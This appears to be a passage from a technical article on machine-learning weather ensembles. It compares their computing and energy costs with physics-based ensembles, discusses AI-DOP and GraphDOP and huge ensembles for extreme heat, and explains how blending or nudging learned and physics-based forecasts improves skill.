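Much of the energy saving comes from the coarser grid. Making a physics model's grid three times finer gives it nine times as many columns and requires time steps about a third as long, so computation grows roughly with the cube of the refinement. Coarsening the grid from 9 km to the 31 km used by AIFS ENS would cut computation by a factor of (31/9)³, or about 41. If energy use fell in proportion, a physics-based ensemble at 31 km would use about 25 times as much energy as AIFS ENS, rather than 1,000 times.

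*The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also reports computing savings at NOAA, the US weather agency. NOAA's learned ensemble, AIGEFS, takes about 9 percent of the computing of its physics-based ensemble, GEFS, at the same resolution. NOAA's learned single forecast takes 0.3 percent of the computing of its physics-based counterpart, but that counterpart has a finer grid.

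The relevant ratio depends on the user. For large-scale weather a week ahead, AIFS ENS generally has smaller errors despite its coarse grid, so the full thousandfold saving in computing applies. Someone who needs the wind in a particular valley at three in the afternoon benefits from the physics-based ensemble's extra computing, because AIFS ENS produces output only every six hours and offers few derived products. ECMWF still calls its physics-based ensemble "indispensable" for high-resolution forecasts and for processes that link the atmosphere to the ocean and land. These limits are partly specific to AIFS ENS, since Google's WeatherNext 3 already makes hourly forecasts on a grid of about 10 km near the ground.

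ECMWF's figures are for generating forecasts, with no mention of training. Training one copy of FourCastNet took a week on four GPUs, or roughly 670 GPU-hours. AIFS ENS uses as many for about 200 days of forecasts, and developers have to retrain their models after major upgrades. But even if training used ten times as much energy as all the forecasts ever made with a version, the total would still be about one-ninetieth of the energy used by the physics-based ensemble.

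Diffusion models such as GenCast tend to save less computing time, because they run their network many times per step. If one needed 20 passes for each of thirty 12-hour steps, a 15-day forecast would take 600 passes, against 60 for AIFS ENS. This can limit research as well as daily use. Abdi and colleagues set aside four months of data for testing HRRRCast but ran its diffusion model on only ten days because it needed so much computation. Training on the CRPS also takes extra computation, because the computer has to run several members for every example (ECMWF uses four).

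### The physics behind a learned forecast

AIFS ENS still depends on a physics-based system for its training data and its daily starting states. Its members start from the same states as the physics-based ensemble, interpolated to a coarser grid, according to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026). ECMWF must therefore produce the main analysis, the ensemble of data assimilations and the singular vectors before AIFS ENS can run.

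Preparing the starting states can easily take more computing than the learned forecast. Vaisala, a company that sells weather instruments, writes that data assimilation dominates the computing time of AIFS. If preparing the starting states takes as much energy as a physics-based ensemble forecast, replacing that forecast with a learned one would cut total energy use by about half, not by 99.9 percent.

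The smaller saving applies to a weather centre that wants to replace its whole system. A national weather service that downloads ECMWF's starting states doesn't pay to produce them, so it keeps nearly all of the saving from the learned forecast. The alternatives to a learned ensemble also depend on inputs that are easy to overlook.

| Method | What runs for each forecast | What else it depends on |
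|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | Dozens of physics-model runs | An analysis and perturbed starting states |
| Learned ensemble | Dozens of network runs | An analysis, usually perturbed starting states, and decades of reanalysis for training |
| Single forecast with predicted uncertainty | One run and a small calculation | An analysis and a record of past forecasts and their errors |
| Statistical correction | An existing ensemble and a small calculation | Everything that ensemble needs, plus past forecasts and observations |

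### Forecasting without an analysis

ECMWF is also trying to forecast without an analysis. In AI-DOP (direct observation prediction), a network learns to predict future observations from past ones. It uses no reanalysis for training and no analysis to start a forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that runs every day in real time. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows to build its own estimate of the atmosphere's state, then forecasts from that estimate. The forecast is ready within minutes of the last observations arriving. ECMWF runs one version on a grid of about 100 km and another on a grid of about 30 km, and both use only some of the available observations.

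*AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier design, GraphDOP, against ECMWF's physics model at the same resolution for June 2022. Near the ground in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's temperature error began at 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the physics model, and stayed lower until about day four. Its wind errors were lower for all ten days. Higher up, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, then the physics model was better. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, perhaps partly because it lacked snow observations.

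The results near the ground probably overstate GraphDOP's skill. It was trained to predict the same kinds of observations that Boucher and colleagues used to evaluate it, so it could learn local biases that a statistical correction would also have removed from the physics-based forecast. GraphDOP was also trained on squared error, which favors blurred forecasts, and it produces one forecast instead of an ensemble. The test is good evidence that a network can find a usable starting state without a physics model, but it provides little evidence of how well such a network would estimate uncertainty.

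### Ensembles with thousands of members

Other researchers have used learned forecasts, which take little compute, to run far more members. CW3E, a weather research centre in California, describes a learned ensemble that produces 540 five-day forecasts in five minutes on one GPU. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (Mahesh, 2024) presents a learned system that could produce ensembles of 1,000 to 10,000 members, which it describes as infeasible with physics-based models.

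In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) ran 7,424 members from every day of June, July and August 2023, then the hottest summer on record. They trained 29 networks separately and started each one from 256 states perturbed by breeding. The forecasts from each start date took 45 minutes on 256 GPUs. Storing just 12 quantities for the whole summer took about 2 petabytes, so they published the trained networks and code to let others recreate the members they need.

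The CRPS was less than about 5 percent better with 7,424 members than with 58. A small gain was expected, since the formula predicts about 1.7 percent. The larger ensemble was more useful for estimating the chance of extreme heat. For one ten-day forecast near Shreveport, Louisiana, the small ensemble gave a 17 percent chance and the large one 18 percent. But the 95 percent range for sampling error was 9 to 28 percent with the small ensemble and 17 to 19 percent with the large one.

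Mahesh and colleagues also scored the forecasts only where extreme heat occurred, using only the members that predicted it. On this score, the large ensemble was about 20 percent better. Its larger number of members could explain most of that improvement. At Shreveport, 10 members of the small ensemble and 1,340 of the large one predicted extreme heat, which should improve the score by about 9 percent. If only five members of the small ensemble had done so, the expected improvement would be about 17 percent. A score restricted to extremes that happened can also favor a model that predicts too many of them, but the large ensemble's overall calibration was no worse.

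In 3.5 percent of cases with above-average temperatures, every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was too cool. The huge ensemble had a hot enough member in the vast majority of these cases, mostly because of its size. Even in a perfect 50-member ensemble, every member would be too cool in one case out of 51, and nearly all of those cases would have above-average temperatures.

A larger ensemble can also help researchers study how an extreme develops. Kansas City had a dangerously hot and humid day in August 2023. Ten days ahead, no member of ECMWF's ensemble predicted both the heat and the humidity, but some of the larger ensemble's 7,424 members did. Others showed a hotter, drier day or no heatwave. Nobody could have known in advance which member would be right, but researchers can compare the members afterwards to see what made the difference.

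*Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) reports that, across 30 percent of the world's land, its huge ensemble produced hotter extremes than statistical extrapolation from smaller physics-based ensembles did. It concludes that very large ensembles describe the worst cases much better. But some of the extra heat could come from faults in the neural networks, and observations of a single summer can't show how hot it might have been.

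### More members don't remove a shared bias

Running more members reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the temperature has a 1 percent chance of exceeding some threshold, the possible temperatures follow a bell curve, and every member is too cold by half a standard deviation. The model's chance of exceeding the threshold is then 0.24 percent. With 50 members, the estimate would be too noisy to look precise, but with 7,424 members it would typically be within 0.06 percentage points of 0.24 percent, so it would look precise despite being about a quarter of the true chance.

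The huge ensemble shows signs of this problem. Ten days ahead, just over 1 percent of the ERA5 values lay outside its range, on a strict test that allows for sampling error. A perfect ensemble of that size should leave out less than 0.1 percent. In 0.32 percent of the above-average cases, ECMWF's ensemble had a hot enough member and the huge one didn't. Mahesh and colleagues suggest that a biased ensemble mean could be the cause. Using 29 networks didn't solve this, perhaps because they all shared the same design and training data.

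### Combining physics-based and learned members

Members from a system with different errors can help where more of the same can't. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, give a formula for the gain. If a forecaster combines the probabilities from two ensembles with weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1, then

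combined CRPS = w₁ × CRPS₁ + w₂ × CRPS₂ − w₁w₂C

C measures how much the two forecasts disagree. It is the squared difference between their probabilities, added up over all thresholds. If both ensembles have a CRPS of 1 and C is 0.4, an equal mixture of the two has a CRPS of 1 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.9. If the two forecasts are always identical, C is zero and combining them does not improve the score, however many members they have.

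Sop Nkuiate and colleagues tested this on temperature at UK weather stations from November 2024 to January 2025. They combined AIFS-CRPS with MOGREPS-UK, the UK Met Office's detailed physics-based ensemble, and gave the better system 80 percent of the weight. The mixture beat both systems at every lead time from one to five days. A mixture of MOGREPS-UK and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did about as well, so the gain didn't depend on including a machine learning system. Combining ECMWF's two ensembles gave worse forecasts at almost every lead time.

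Two days ahead, disagreement between the paired systems lowered their combined score by about 12 percent for MOGREPS-UK with AIFS-CRPS, 11 percent for MOGREPS-UK with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and 9 percent for the two ECMWF systems. AIFS-CRPS was trained on ERA5, which ECMWF produced with an earlier version of its physics model, so the two ECMWF systems may share some errors. But the mixtures differed mostly because MOGREPS-UK was the most accurate system at these stations. MOGREPS-UK also has only 18 members, so some of the improvement came from adding members of any kind. The weights were chosen using scores from the test period, which slightly favours the mixtures.

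In December 2025, NOAA deployed HGEFS, a global ensemble that pools 31 members from GEFS with 31 from AIGEFS. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that AIGEFS alone gives useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than GEFS, although Wang and colleagues had described the two as comparable two months earlier. They found HGEFS consistently better than both on a CRPS-based skill score, the error of the ensemble mean and the ratio of spread to error, but their summary doesn't give the size of the improvement. Doubling a calibrated ensemble from 31 to 62 members would by itself improve the CRPS by about 1.6 percent, so a small gain would not be evidence that mixing the models helped.

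HGEFS predicts hurricane tracks better than GEFS but hurricane intensity worse. Polichtchouk and colleagues avoided this trade-off at ECMWF by using learned forecasts to steer the physics model. They paired each physics-based member with a learned member that started from the same state. At every time step, they pulled the physics-based member's temperature and rotating winds towards those of its partner, at a rate of

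(learned value − physics-based value) / 12 hours

The correction applies only in the lower atmosphere and only to patterns wider than about 2,000 km, so the physics model still calculates individual storms. If a physics-based member is 3 degrees warmer than its partner over an area that large, the correction cools it by 0.25 degrees an hour.

In daily forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026, this extended useful forecasts by up to two days in the tropics and about half a day elsewhere. Tropical cyclone track forecasts improved with no loss of accuracy in intensity. Forecasts of near-surface temperature and of wind over the ocean improved by up to 15 percent when measured against ECMWF's own analysis, but by only 1 to 3 percent against surface stations. The learned model needed only a coarse grid, with a spacing of about 120 km, so it added little computing. But both this method and HGEFS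 still run a full physics-based ensemble, so they improve the forecast but don't reduce the computing it needs.
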